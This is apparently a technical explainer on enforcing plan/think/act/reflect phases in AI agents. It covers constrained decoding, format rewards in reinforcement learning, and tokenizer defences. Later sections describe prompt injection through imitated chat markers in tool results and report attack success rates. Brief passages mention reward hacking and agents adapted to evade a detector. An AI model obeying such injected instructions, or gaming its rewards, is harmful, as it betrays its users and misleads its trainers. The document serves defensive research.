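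However, in the experiments in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, ASAp could take thousands of samples to start converging, which led *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) to call it inefficient in practice. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, compared ASAp with masking on 14 small grammars for logical formulas, using Mistral-7B. ASAp took 16.62 seconds per output on average, against 2.97 for masking. With a limit of 100 samples, it also ended up further than masking from the correct probabilities on 11 of the 14 grammars. ASAp may need far more than 100 samples, so this result is better evidence of how much sampling it needs than of its accuracy after a long run.

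Özgü and colleagues' alternative, SHIM, does most of its computation before generation. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model, label each one as valid or invalid, and train a small statistical model to predict c from the candidate token and the current position in the grammar. During generation, SHIM uses this prediction to adjust the probabilities of the tokens that the mask allows, so the output is still guaranteed to follow the grammar. The simpler of two full versions came closer than masking to the correct probabilities on 12 of the 14 grammars and took 2.52 seconds per output. It also did better on three of four database queries. This is promising for a scaffold that reuses one grammar many times, but they did not test agents with phases.

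Distortion is probably a smaller problem in free text than in narrow fields. If the model would keep the phase format 98% of the time anyway, c is close to 1 for most of the tokens it is likely to choose, and the correction changes little. Distortion matters more when a developer offers a short list of answers or tool names and leaves out the one the model would have chosen. In the recommendation example, the easiest fix is to add "Pay once" to the list.

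The same reasoning suggests that developers should keep the instructions even when they use a grammar. When the prompt describes the format, the model is less likely to begin an output that the mask will later block. Anthropic's service automatically adds a description of the required format to the prompt when a developer turns on constrained decoding.

### What the guarantee covers

A grammar can guarantee the form of what the model writes, but not that the content is right. The invoice grammar accepts a call to read payroll.txt, a plan consisting of one full stop, and a final total of £2,880. A developer could restrict the path to a list of known files, but no grammar can check whether the agent counted the duplicate.

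Enforcing the format also can't guarantee that the model finishes. Every service limits the number of tokens in a reply, and if the model reaches the limit during the think phase, the reply has no closing tag and no action. XGrammar can set a separate token limit for a section of free text. When the section reaches that limit, the mask blocks everything except the closing tag. This leaves room for the act phase if the section limits are well below the overall one, but it may cut the reasoning off mid-sentence.

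Anthropic's *Structured outputs* shows what such a guarantee looks like in a commercial service. Developers can require that Claude's answer match a JSON format, that its tool calls have valid names and inputs, or both. The page lists three exceptions:

- If Claude refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal takes precedence over the format.
- If the reply reaches its token limit, it may be incomplete.
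- If the format has a list of permitted values, Claude may return one of them with different capital letters, and the service won't report an error.

The service also can't enforce some rules a developer might expect, such as a minimum value for a number or a maximum length for text. A program that needs a positive total still has to check the value itself.

The grammar doesn't apply to Claude's thinking, so it can't impose a plan or reflect phase there. A developer might instead put the phases in the answer, as JSON fields named "plan", "think", "act" and "reflect". These fields carry the same risk of refusal as other requests for visible reasoning, so Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation. The order of the fields can also change, because the service always writes required fields before optional ones. If "plan" were optional and "act" required, Claude would write the action before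 the plan. Marking every field as required keeps them in the intended order.

### Tools that work only in the act phase

The strongest method is to enforce the phases in the program that runs the tools. That program tracks the current phase and rejects any call made outside the act phase, whatever the model writes. If the invoice agent writes a correctly formatted payment request while it is planning, the program doesn't carry it out.

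A program that sends a separate request for each phase can also stop the model from writing tool calls too early. XGrammar's "tool_choice" setting can turn tools off during planning and thinking, then turn them on for the act phase. It can also limit the agent to certain tools or require a specific one. But requiring a call in every act phase would be a mistake, because the agent would have to call a tool even when it was ready to answer. Another setting limits the agent to one call per response. Without it, the agent could make several calls before reflecting on the first.

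Developers can write more detailed rules about the order of actions. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) represents an agent as a set of explicit states, and the agent moves between them by choosing tools. Developers then restrict those choices in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else. For the invoice agent, a rule could forbid payment until the agent has read the file and completed a reflect phase. Software can check such a rule against the possible sequences of states, which can confirm that the reflect phase took place but not that the agent looked for duplicates.

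On some hosted models, a request may fail if the program changes the tool list between phases, for example by removing the payment tool for planning and restoring it for acting. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on models with this feature, a thinking block is valid only if everything before it stays the same, including the tool list. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a beta feature that lets a program add a tool mid-conversation without editing the original list, so the program could introduce the payment tool when the first act phase begins. It is simpler to leave the list alone and have the program reject calls made in the wrong phase.

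## How are models trained to keep the format?

Constrained decoding distorts a model's choices least when the model would have kept the format anyway. Training can teach a model to keep the format by changing its own probabilities instead of overriding them at each step. Developers mostly combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate finished traces, with reinforcement learning, in which part of the reward can depend on the form of the output.

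### Imitating finished traces

For supervised fine-tuning, developers collect complete traces in the desired format and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For the invoice agent, one training example would be the whole trace from the first plan to the final answer, including the markers. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

```
loss = − Σ m_t · log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))
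```

Here x is the task, y_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives to that token. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for everything else. Tool results get a 0 because the program inserts them. Without the mask, the invoice agent would also learn to predict the contents of invoices.txt, which would train it to make up invoices.

People can write the training traces by hand, which is slow, or a stronger model can generate them and a parser can discard the malformed ones. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, give the cost of annotating intermediate steps as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

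The loss also weights all tokens equally. A missing closing tag may add no more to the loss than an unexpected adjective, although only the missing tag prevents the parser from extracting the answer. Since the training examples contain no mistakes, the model gets no practice in continuing after its own. Reinforcement learning helps with both problems because it scores whole outputs that the model produced.

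Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. Jin and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models under the same conditions to answer questions with a search engine. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a general model, and the other was a reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Early in training, the reasoning model rarely started a search, which Jin and colleagues attribute to its weaker ability to follow instructions about the search format. With one training algorithm, it ended at 34.4% average accuracy, against 43.4% for the general model. With another, its training collapsed and it reached only 10.0%, against 42.0%. Developers usually run a short round of supervised fine-tuning, known as a cold start, before reinforcement learning to make sure the right tags appear often enough to reward.

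### Checking the form with a program

Rewarding only correct answers still teaches some of the format, because the grader has to find the answer. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model puts its reasoning in think tags and its final answer inside a box command. The grader extracts the boxed answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer outside the box gets 0. Such a grader doesn't check the rest of the format, such as whether a plan came before an action, so developers add a format reward for that.

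The simplest format reward is all or nothing. A program compares the output with a pattern, such as one think section followed by one answer section, and gives the reward only if the whole output matches. This check is easy to write, but an output with one missing tag gets the same reward as an output with no tags. If the model never produces a matching output at the start of training, the reward gives it nothing to learn from.

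Partial credit avoids this. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic problems, such as finding true and false values that satisfy a formula. They adapted two format rewards from Open-R1, an open-source project by Hugging Face:

- The first gives 0.25 for each of four tags (opening and closing think, opening and closing answer) that appears exactly once.
- The second looks for a think section followed by an answer section, and pays the share of the output's characters that this match covers. If a tenth of the output is chatter before the think tag, the reward is 0.9.

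The two checks catch different mistakes. The tag counter ignores order, so an answer followed by its reasoning gets the full tag-count reward but no pattern reward. The pattern allows at most one whitespace character between the sections, so an ordinary blank line between them also reduces the pattern reward to zero. If the invoice agent accurately quoted the stray closing think tag from the supplier's note, it would lose 0.25 of the tag-count reward because the counter would find two closing tags.

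Zhao and colleagues gave each format reward a weight of 0.05, against 1.0 for a correct answer. They capped outputs at 8,192 tokens and excluded any that hit the cap from the update, because the format rewards would otherwise have penalized long reasoning for lacking a closing tag. A 14-billion-parameter model trained the same way went from 12.9% to 70.8% accuracy on one of its training tasks. The format rewards' share of that gain is unknown because there was no run without them.

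Another option is to reward a loose pattern and then a strict one. The loose pattern accepts the sections in the right order wherever they appear. The strict one also requires exact line breaks and no text outside the tags. A model can earn the loose reward early in training and the strict one later.

Agents that use tools need more rules. Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, trained a small model to answer questions by sending queries to other language models. It writes a query in search tags, and the program returns the reply in info tags. Their check has these rules:

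- Every section must open and close properly, and no section may be inside another.
- The output must begin with a think section and end with an answer section, and there may be only one answer.
- Every search section must have a matching info section.
- Every query must name one of the available models, followed by a colon and a question.

The format reward is −1 for any violation and 0 otherwise. A violation also cancels the rewards for accuracy and low cost, so any answer in a broken format scores −1, even a correct one. Zhang and colleagues report that training without the format reward was less stable and that the model often wrote meaningless text, but they give no figures for this.

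A format reward enforces only what the program checks, which may be less than what the prompt asks for. Router-R1's prompt tells the model to reason in think tags every time it receives new information, but the rules above require only one think section, at the start. In a published example about where an Inca emperor's father died, one model replies that it doesn't know. Router-R1 sends the same question to a larger model and then answers, without a think section after either reply. This output breaks the prompt's instruction twice but none of the rules above.

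Jin and colleagues use a program to reject outputs that break the format. It first counts the tags to check that each opening tag has a closing one. It then steps through the output, tracking the current state much like the automaton in constrained decoding. A search or an answer may come only directly after a think section, and the model has to think again after a search result. For a scaffold with plan, think, act and reflect phases, a similar check could require a reflection after every tool result.

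### Weighing form against correctness

Once a program can check the format, the developer has to decide how much it should count. Jin and colleagues set this with one number, λ, between 0 and 1:

| | Right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

The table is equivalent to a weighted sum. If c is 1 for a correct answer and f is 1 for a correct format, and both are otherwise 0, then

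```
reward = (1 − λ) · c + λ · f
```

Correct format adds λ to the reward, whether or not the answer is right. At λ = 0.5, a well-formed wrong answer earns as much as a malformed right one, which matches the equal weighting of format and accuracy in R1-Zero's training. Above 0.5, the well-formed wrong answer earns more. Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and to 0.4 for those with 7 billion.

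Jin and colleagues also varied λ in one set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. A small λ had little effect. Larger values made training converge faster, but a very large one lowered final accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting to the format.

### How a small reward becomes a strong push

The training algorithm may rescale the seemingly modest λ of 0.2. Zhao and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as did Jin and colleagues in half of their runs. In GRPO, the model produces a group of rollouts for the same task, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest. According to *Explorer-Zero* (2026), this comparison replaces a learned value function, a separate estimate of expected reward.

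The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage. In the standard version, this is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)
```

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the invoice agent produces four rollouts, one for each combination of right or wrong total and right or wrong format. With λ = 0.2, the rewards are 1 (both right), 0.8 (only the total right), 0.2 (only the format right) and 0 (both wrong). Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. Dividing these by their standard deviation, √0.17 or about 0.412, gives advantages of about 1.21, 0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. The rollout with the right total in the wrong format still has a clearly positive advantage, so here the format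 reward changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

The other reward designs score the same four rollouts differently. The only format error here is a missing closing think tag. Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage.

| Rollout | No format reward | λ = 0.2 | SATQuest's rewards | Router-R1's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right total, well formed | 1; 1.00 | 1; 1.21 | 1.10; 1.06 | 1; 1.51 |
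| Right total, tag missing | 1; 1.00 | 0.8; 0.73 | 1.04; 0.94 | −1; −0.90 |
| Wrong total, well formed | 0; −1.00 | 0.2; −0.73 | 0.10; −0.94 | 0; 0.30 |
| Wrong total, tag missing | 0; −1.00 | 0; −1.21 | 0.04; −1.06 | −1; −0.90 |

SATQuest's small weights hardly change the results. Router-R1's rule reverses the middle rows, so training would discourage the right total and encourage £2,880. The last column applies this rule under GRPO, with no reward for low cost, whereas Router-R1 used PPO, which relies on a learned value function. The rule makes sense if a malformed output is useless to the program, but it harshly penalizes a correct answer with one missing tag.

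On hard tasks, where every rollout in a group may be wrong, the format reward's weight λ can have no effect on the advantages. Suppose all the rollouts have the wrong total and half are well formed. With λ = 0.2, the rewards are 0.2 and 0, and their average and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are 1 and −1. With λ = 0.01 the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The update is as strong as it would be with no format reward and half the answers right, but it depends only on format. The same happens when every answer is right and only the format varies.

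A format reward can be useful early in training. Without it, all the answers in a group of wrong answers get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Rewarding the format lets the model at least learn to write its search queries properly, which it needs to do before it can find any answers.

Later in training, the effect is less desirable. If the model keeps the format 98% of the time, a group of sixteen rollouts, the size Zhao and colleagues used, has about a 28% chance of including at least one malformed rollout. If exactly one is malformed and all sixteen answers are wrong, the malformed rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get 0.26 each, again regardless of λ. If all sixteen are well formed, the format reward cancels out and only correctness affects the advantages.

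GRPO usually applies a rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote, including the reasoning between the tags. When every answer in a group is wrong, the format reward therefore makes the mistaken reasoning in well-formed rollouts more likely, along with their tags. This effect should average out over many groups if the reasoning is unrelated to the format. But if shorter reasoning is less likely to be missing its closing tag, for example, the format reward will also favour shorter reasoning.

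A developer can limit this by not dividing by the standard deviation. In the group where half the wrong answers are well formed, the advantages for λ = 0.2 would then be 0.1 and −0.1, in proportion to the weight. Zhao and colleagues kept the division, so their weights of 0.05 could also have their full effect in groups where every answer was wrong.

### What the format reward did for search agents

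Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of a format reward for agents. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with and without this reward, on questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. At each size, they started from both the base model, which has had no training in following instructions, and the "instruct" version, which has. They used both PPO and GRPO to train each model, for twelve comparisons in total.

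The table shows average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks, in per cent, followed by the change on each benchmark in percentage points. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. Questions in the first three benchmarks mostly require one fact, while those in the last four require combining several.

| Model and algorithm | Average without → with | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Musique | Bamboogle |
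|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base, PPO | 30.3 → 38.9 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +8.7 | +11.4 | +10.1 | +23.5 |
| 3B base, GRPO | 31.2 → 38.2 | +0.8 | +1.9 | +2.2 | +7.5 | +10.9 | +8.2 | +17.9 |
| 3B instruct, PPO | 32.5 → 33.4 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| 3B instruct, GRPO | 33.6 → 31.9 | −5.1 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −3.4 | −1.0 | −2.6 | +3.4 |
| 7B base, PPO | 43.1 → 43.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +3.0 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
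| 7B base, GRPO | 35.0 → 42.0 | +6.3 | +7.2 | +5.4 | +8.6 | +10.7 | +5.5 | +5.1 |
| 7B instruct, PPO | 38.5 → 37.0 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −9.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 7B instruct, GRPO | 39.6 → 37.8 | −3.6 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.9 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| 14B base, PPO | 47.9 → 45.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −3.9 | −2.6 | −6.0 |
| 14B base, GRPO | 46.2 → 49.1 | +8.5 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.7 | +3.1 | +0.8 |
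| 14B instruct, PPO | 43.3 → 45.6 | +2.5 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +4.3 | +1.4 | +2.0 |
| 14B instruct, GRPO | 44.6 → 47.1 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +4.6 | +2.0 | +2.4 |

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the format reward helped base models more than instruct models, as they conclude. Across six comparisons for each type, base models gained 4.0 points on average and instruct models gained 0.1. Their claim that the reward consistently improves final performance is too strong, since the average score fell in four of the twelve comparisons.

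The format reward probably helps base models more because they often fail to write a valid search query, so they get no search results and little reward. The format reward teaches them that step directly. This would also explain why the smallest base model gained most on questions that need several facts, and so often several searches. Instruct models can already follow the format fairly well, so they have less to gain.

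Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Bamboogle has only about 120 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 0.8 points. The gains of 7 to 9 points for three of the base models are much less likely to be noise. Comparisons between sizes are less reliable because the 7-billion-parameter models had twice the λ of the others.

It is worth measuring how often the model breaks the format before adding a reward for keeping it. If an agent already formats nearly all of its tool calls correctly, constrained decoding can prevent the remaining format errors, and the reward can depend only on whether the answer is correct.

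### Paying for what a phase achieves

A model gets a format reward for including a reflect section, whether or not the reflection catches the duplicate invoice. To train useful reflections, the developer has to base the reward on their effects. Those effects are harder to check than the format, and results so far are mixed.

Jin and colleagues tried a simple reward for the search step. When the format was right but the final answer was wrong, the model got an extra 0.1 if the correct answer appeared in the pages it had retrieved. This rewarded the model for what its search found as well as for using the right tags, but it didn't help. With PPO, average accuracy fell from 38.9% to 34.0% for the 3-billion-parameter base model and from 43.4% to 41.9% for the 7-billion one. With GRPO, it rose by 0.3 points for the smaller model and fell by 1.0 point for the larger. Jin and colleagues suggest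 that the reward for a correct final answer already teaches good searching, since a useful search makes a correct answer more likely. The extra reward may only have taught the model to retrieve pages that happened to contain the right words.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the final reward alone can shape a phase. When they replaced the search engine with one that returned random passages, the model soon stopped searching. The format check allowed this because an answer may directly follow thinking. An optional phase that contributes nothing can therefore disappear during training. If the format had required a search, the model would presumably have kept writing useless queries.

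The final reward is less informative on long tasks, where an agent may take dozens of actions and learn only at the end whether it succeeded. A run that succeeds after twenty pointless steps gets the same reward as an efficient one, so training reinforces the pointless steps too. In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to correct this by also rewarding individual steps. Their agent tags its steps as planning, exploring, reflecting or monitoring progress, and fixed rules reward the actions that contribute to solving the problem. The training algorithm combines these rewards with the final reward and, like GRPO, doesn't use a learned value function.

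For the invoice agent, rules of this kind might look as follows:

| Tag | A reward for the tag's presence | A reward for what the step achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The step contains a plan | The step contains a plan and the final total is right |
| Explore | The agent labels a step as exploration | The agent opens a relevant file it hasn't read before |
| Reflection | The agent writes a reflection after an error | The next action avoids the error and succeeds |
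| Monitor | The agent writes a progress report | The report matches the program's log of completed steps |

A program can check everything in the right-hand column without understanding the reasoning, as long as it has a record of the actions and their results. Simulated environments provide such records, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their method in two of them. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, and ScienceWorld has school-level science tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 83.6% on the most difficult unseen split of the tasks. *RLVMR* also reports fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors, but the step rewards are meant to encourage such behaviour, so success on unseen tasks is stronger evidence for the method.

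Rules for individual tags can still reward the wrong behavior. In the table above, the planning rule rewards every plan in a successful run, including one that just says "do the task". The explore rule needs a list of relevant files; otherwise the agent could earn rewards by opening every file on the disk. The reflection rule credits a reflection for a success that might have happened without it.

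A developer can also train a model to choose among reasoning moves, such as working forwards, criticising a step and refining it. The model first learns the moves from synthetic traces that contain a variety of them, then learns to choose between them through reinforcement learning. This gives it more freedom than a fixed order of phases. Rewards based on length can encourage it to explore more before it answers, but length is a poor measure of quality. A long critique of the invoice total may be no better than a single remark that both invoices have the same number. A rule tied to the next action at least tests whether the critique had a visible result.

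*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues more generally that most step rewards are given for steps that look like retrieval, reflection or verification, without estimating whether the step contributed to success. Its method estimates that contribution by intervening on the trace, such as by deleting a step.

In the invoice task, one could run the agent many times from the same point, with and without the reflection, and count how often it reached the correct total of £1,440. If it did so in 90% of runs with the reflection and 40% without, the reflection's credit would be 0.5. A reflection containing only "I should check my work carefully" would pass any format check, but it might leave the rate at 40%, and its credit would then be zero.

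This kind of credit reduced reward hacking, in which an agent gets its reward by means the developer didn't intend. In *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, the measured rate was 3.9%, compared with 7.2% for a baseline that had the same information. A human audit found a similar drop, from 8.1% to 4.6%. The rate rose to 7.1% when the testers adapted the agents' behaviour to evade the detector, so the method doesn't eliminate the problem. Reruns like those in the invoice example would also add many rollouts for each step they test.

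A second model could instead grade each phase and recognise a vague reflection that a fixed rule would accept. However, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) warns that rewards from a model lead to reward hacking and bias, and make training more expensive. In its method, the agent reflects on past attempts at a task and uses those reflections to guide the next attempt. If training rewards the total result over several attempts, a useful reflection earns reward by improving the later ones, and nobody has to write a rule for the reflect tag. This suits tasks that an agent can safely repeat, such as reading invoices, but an agent that pays them would need a simulated bank account to train on.

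## How are control tokens kept out of free text?

A marker can end up in free text because the agent writes it there or because the program passes it in from outside, like the stray closing think tag on the supplier's invoice. A grammar can stop the agent from writing a marker but has no effect on what the agent reads, which depends on how the tokenizer encodes the text.

### Markers in the agent's own writing

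Under constrained decoding, a free-text section can come with a list of things the model may not write there. XGrammar has one kind of list for strings and another for tokens. The string list is a field named "excludes". In simplified form, the think phase of the invoice agent might use it like this:

```
tag "think":  any_text
                  excludes: ["<plan>", "<act>", "<reflect>", "<function="]
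```

The software tracks how much of a forbidden string the model has written and blocks any token that would complete it, however the model divides the string into tokens. If "<act>" is forbidden, the model can follow "<act" with "ion>" but not with ">". To mention the act tag, an agent has to describe it in words.

The list leaves out the closing think tag because the agent needs that tag to end the phase. But if the agent quotes the stray characters in the supplier's note exactly, the grammar treats the quotation as the end of the phase and allows only the opening act tag next, so the agent has to act before it has finished its thought.

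Excluding tokens by number avoids this. XGrammar's "exclude_token" accepts any single token except the listed ones, and "any_tokens" accepts any number of tokens with the same exclusions. If a control token closes the section, XGrammar automatically excludes it from the free text. In Qwen3, only token 151668 would then end the think phase, and the agent could quote the closing tag by spelling it in ordinary tokens.

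However, a program that parses text, as vLLM's non-streaming method does, can end the thinking phase at a spelled-out tag and show the bookkeeper the rest of the thinking as if it were the answer. A program that looks for token 151668 continues to the real end of the phase.

The developer should therefore forbid strings if the parser searches text, and tokens if it compares token numbers. None of XGrammar's free-text formats accepts both a list of forbidden strings and a list of forbidden tokens, so using one kind of parser throughout is simpler.

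### How a stray tag becomes a control token

The chat template combines the whole conversation, including the supplier's note, into one string for the tokenizer. As Yang, Jang and Lim explain in *Nameless Tokenization* (2026), modern tokenizers look up reserved markers in a table before they divide the rest of the text into ordinary tokens. The lookup does not depend on who wrote each part of the string. In Qwen3, the stray characters in the note therefore become token 151668, the token the model writes when it finishes reasoning.

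The underlying problem is that one function encodes both the template, which has to produce control tokens, and the message content, which should never produce any. If C is the set of control tokens that the template uses, and E(t) is the set of tokens that the encoder produces from a text t, a safe encoder for message content satisfies

```
E(t) ∩ C = ∅   for every text t
```

A standard tokenizer fails this test when t is the written form of a marker. Mistral AI intends its control tokens to exist only as token numbers, but much other software doesn't follow that principle. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six chat and tool markers on a 2025 version of vLLM. All six became control tokens in both user messages and tool results.

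A tag that appears in an invoice by accident may only confuse the agent. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, is more dangerous. If the hidden text also imitates the end of a tool result and the start of a new message, the model receives the same control tokens as it would from a genuine message.

### Five defences

The defences differ in what the agent sees in place of the stray tag:

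| Defence | What happens to the tag in the note |
|---|---|
| Stripping | The program deletes it |
| Masking | The program replaces it with a placeholder |
| Escaping | The program replaces some of its characters with others |
| The split_special_tokens option | The tokenizer encodes it as ordinary tokens, but only if the model's files mark it as special |
| Nameless tokenization | The tokenizer encodes it as ordinary tokens, whatever the model's files say |

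Stripping, masking and escaping all change the text. Stripping and masking also need a complete list of markers, and escaping works only if it covers the characters that the markers use. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested Handlebars, a common templating tool whose default setting escapes text for web pages. That setting rewrites angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or Markdown headings. Every "Human:" label and Markdown heading came through intact, while no marker made of angle brackets did.

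Rashidi then put hidden instructions behind each kind of marker. With GPT-4o mini, escaping reduced the success rate of instructions behind Llama 3's angle-bracket markers from 56% to 12%, but the rate for "Human:" labels stayed at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the instructions that told it to abandon its task, with or without escaping. This kind of escaping would not protect a ReAct-style scaffold that uses labels such as "Final Answer:".

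The usual recommendation is the split_special_tokens option in Hugging Face's tokenizers, which leaves the text unchanged and encodes special markers as ordinary tokens. To test how well it works, Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers could load only by running code from the model's repository. For each of the remaining 256, they checked whether some text in a user message could become one of the template's control tokens.

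By default, it could in all 256. With the option on, it still could in 56.6%. The option covers only tokens that a model's files mark as special, and many developers don't mark the tokens for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. These are the markers that agents depend on most. The results varied widely by developer:

| Developer | Models tested | Still convertible with the option on |
|---|---|---|
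| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

Zhan and colleagues found much the same in their survey of 400 popular chat models. The option missed tool or reasoning markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer setups, which together covered 255 of the 400 models. It missed the think tags of Qwen3-8B, one of those models, so it would have left the stray tag on the invoice as a control token with that model.

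### How nameless tokenization works

Nameless tokenization separates the encoding of template markers from the encoding of everything else. Yang and colleagues do this without changing the model:

1. They copy the tokenizer and empty its table of reserved markers. The copy has the same vocabulary and divides ordinary text in the same way, but no text can produce a control token that only the table could supply.
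2. They fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message will go. Any marker in the result must have come from the template, so they convert it directly to its token number.
3. They put the message content back in and encode everything between the markers with the copied tokenizer. They encode each stretch in one piece, because a cut between template text and message text could change how the tokenizer divides the words there.

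In the invoice task, the template's markers around the tool result would still be control tokens. The stray tag inside the result would become a few ordinary tokens, and the agent would see every character of the note.

Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder that processes trusted and untrusted text separately. They warn that two simpler approaches fail without an error message. The split_special_tokens option misses some markers. Calling the innermost part of the tokenizer directly bypasses the marker table, but it also skips the steps that prepare text for encoding, so it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. Tests that use only plain-text markers would not reveal these errors.

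Emptying the table isn't always enough either, because some models have control tokens in their basic vocabulary, so ordinary encoding can still produce them. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has five such tokens, all tool markers. For these models, Zhan and colleagues' encoder considers every way of dividing the text into tokens, discards those that use a reserved token and picks the one with the fewest tokens from the rest. At least one division always remains because the vocabulary includes a token for every byte.

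These defences should make no difference to text that contains no markers, and in tests they didn't. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method on every attack-free prompt. Zhan and colleagues' encoder changed no tokens in 562 harmless tool outputs.

### The cost to honest text

Some agents have good reason to read markers, such as a coding agent repairing a chat template or an auditor's agent checking logs of other agents' conversations. Yang and colleagues tested how well models can do this, using 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own markers. The model had to copy the block, name its first marker, count the markers or replace each one with "REDACTED". The table shows the average accuracy of five open models, in per cent.

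| Defence | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Stripping | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Without a defence, models do badly because they receive the marker as a control token, and copying it can mean writing the token that ends their own turn. The invoice agent has the same problem when it quotes the supplier's note. A grammar can let the agent spell the tag in ordinary tokens, but the agent is more likely to do so if it also read the tag in ordinary tokens.

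Stripping deletes the control token that the question is about, so the model can't answer. Masking and escaping leave something in its place, so the model can still count or redact the tokens but can't copy them. Masking even beats nameless tokenization at redaction, presumably because a uniform placeholder is easy to find.

The blocks were artificial, so the results don't show how often such text occurs in practice. It is probably rare for most agents. All five conditions scored about 89% on ordinary tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. But stripping could be a poor choice for an agent that works on language-model software.

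### How much authority a control token has

Zhan and colleagues tested whether it matters if the same characters reach the model as one control token or as several ordinary ones. They kept the text fixed and changed only its encoding. They used InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks in which a tool result contains a hidden instruction. The instruction came after imitation markers, and an attack counted as successful if the model called the tool that the instruction named.

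Encoding a marker as ordinary tokens also makes the prompt longer, which might affect the model by itself. For a fair comparison, Zhan and colleagues made a second version of each prompt that kept the control tokens but divided ordinary words elsewhere into smaller pieces until the lengths matched. They measured the difference between the two success rates:

```
gap = success with control tokens − success with ordinary tokens
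```

These are the results for 400 tasks in which the hidden instruction called for a harmful action:

| Model | Control tokens | Ordinary tokens | Gap in points | Same instruction, no imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |

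In a second set of tasks, where the instruction was to steal data, the gap was 39 to 66 points for the first three models and close to zero for Qwen3-8B. So for most of these models, much of an imitation marker's effect comes from how it is encoded.

Training is a likely reason. During instruction training, control tokens appear only at real boundaries between messages, so a model can learn to treat them as a reliable sign that a new message has begun. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction training and found that each responded more strongly to the control tokens afterward.

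Qwen3-8B differs because it can recognise the imitation message from its text, apparently by reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned its reasoning off, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with control tokens rose slightly, which widened the gap from 8 points to 50. The exact spelling of the markers also matters much more on Qwen3-8B. Capitalising one letter of each marker cut the attack's success rate by 39 points, compared with less than 10 on the other models.

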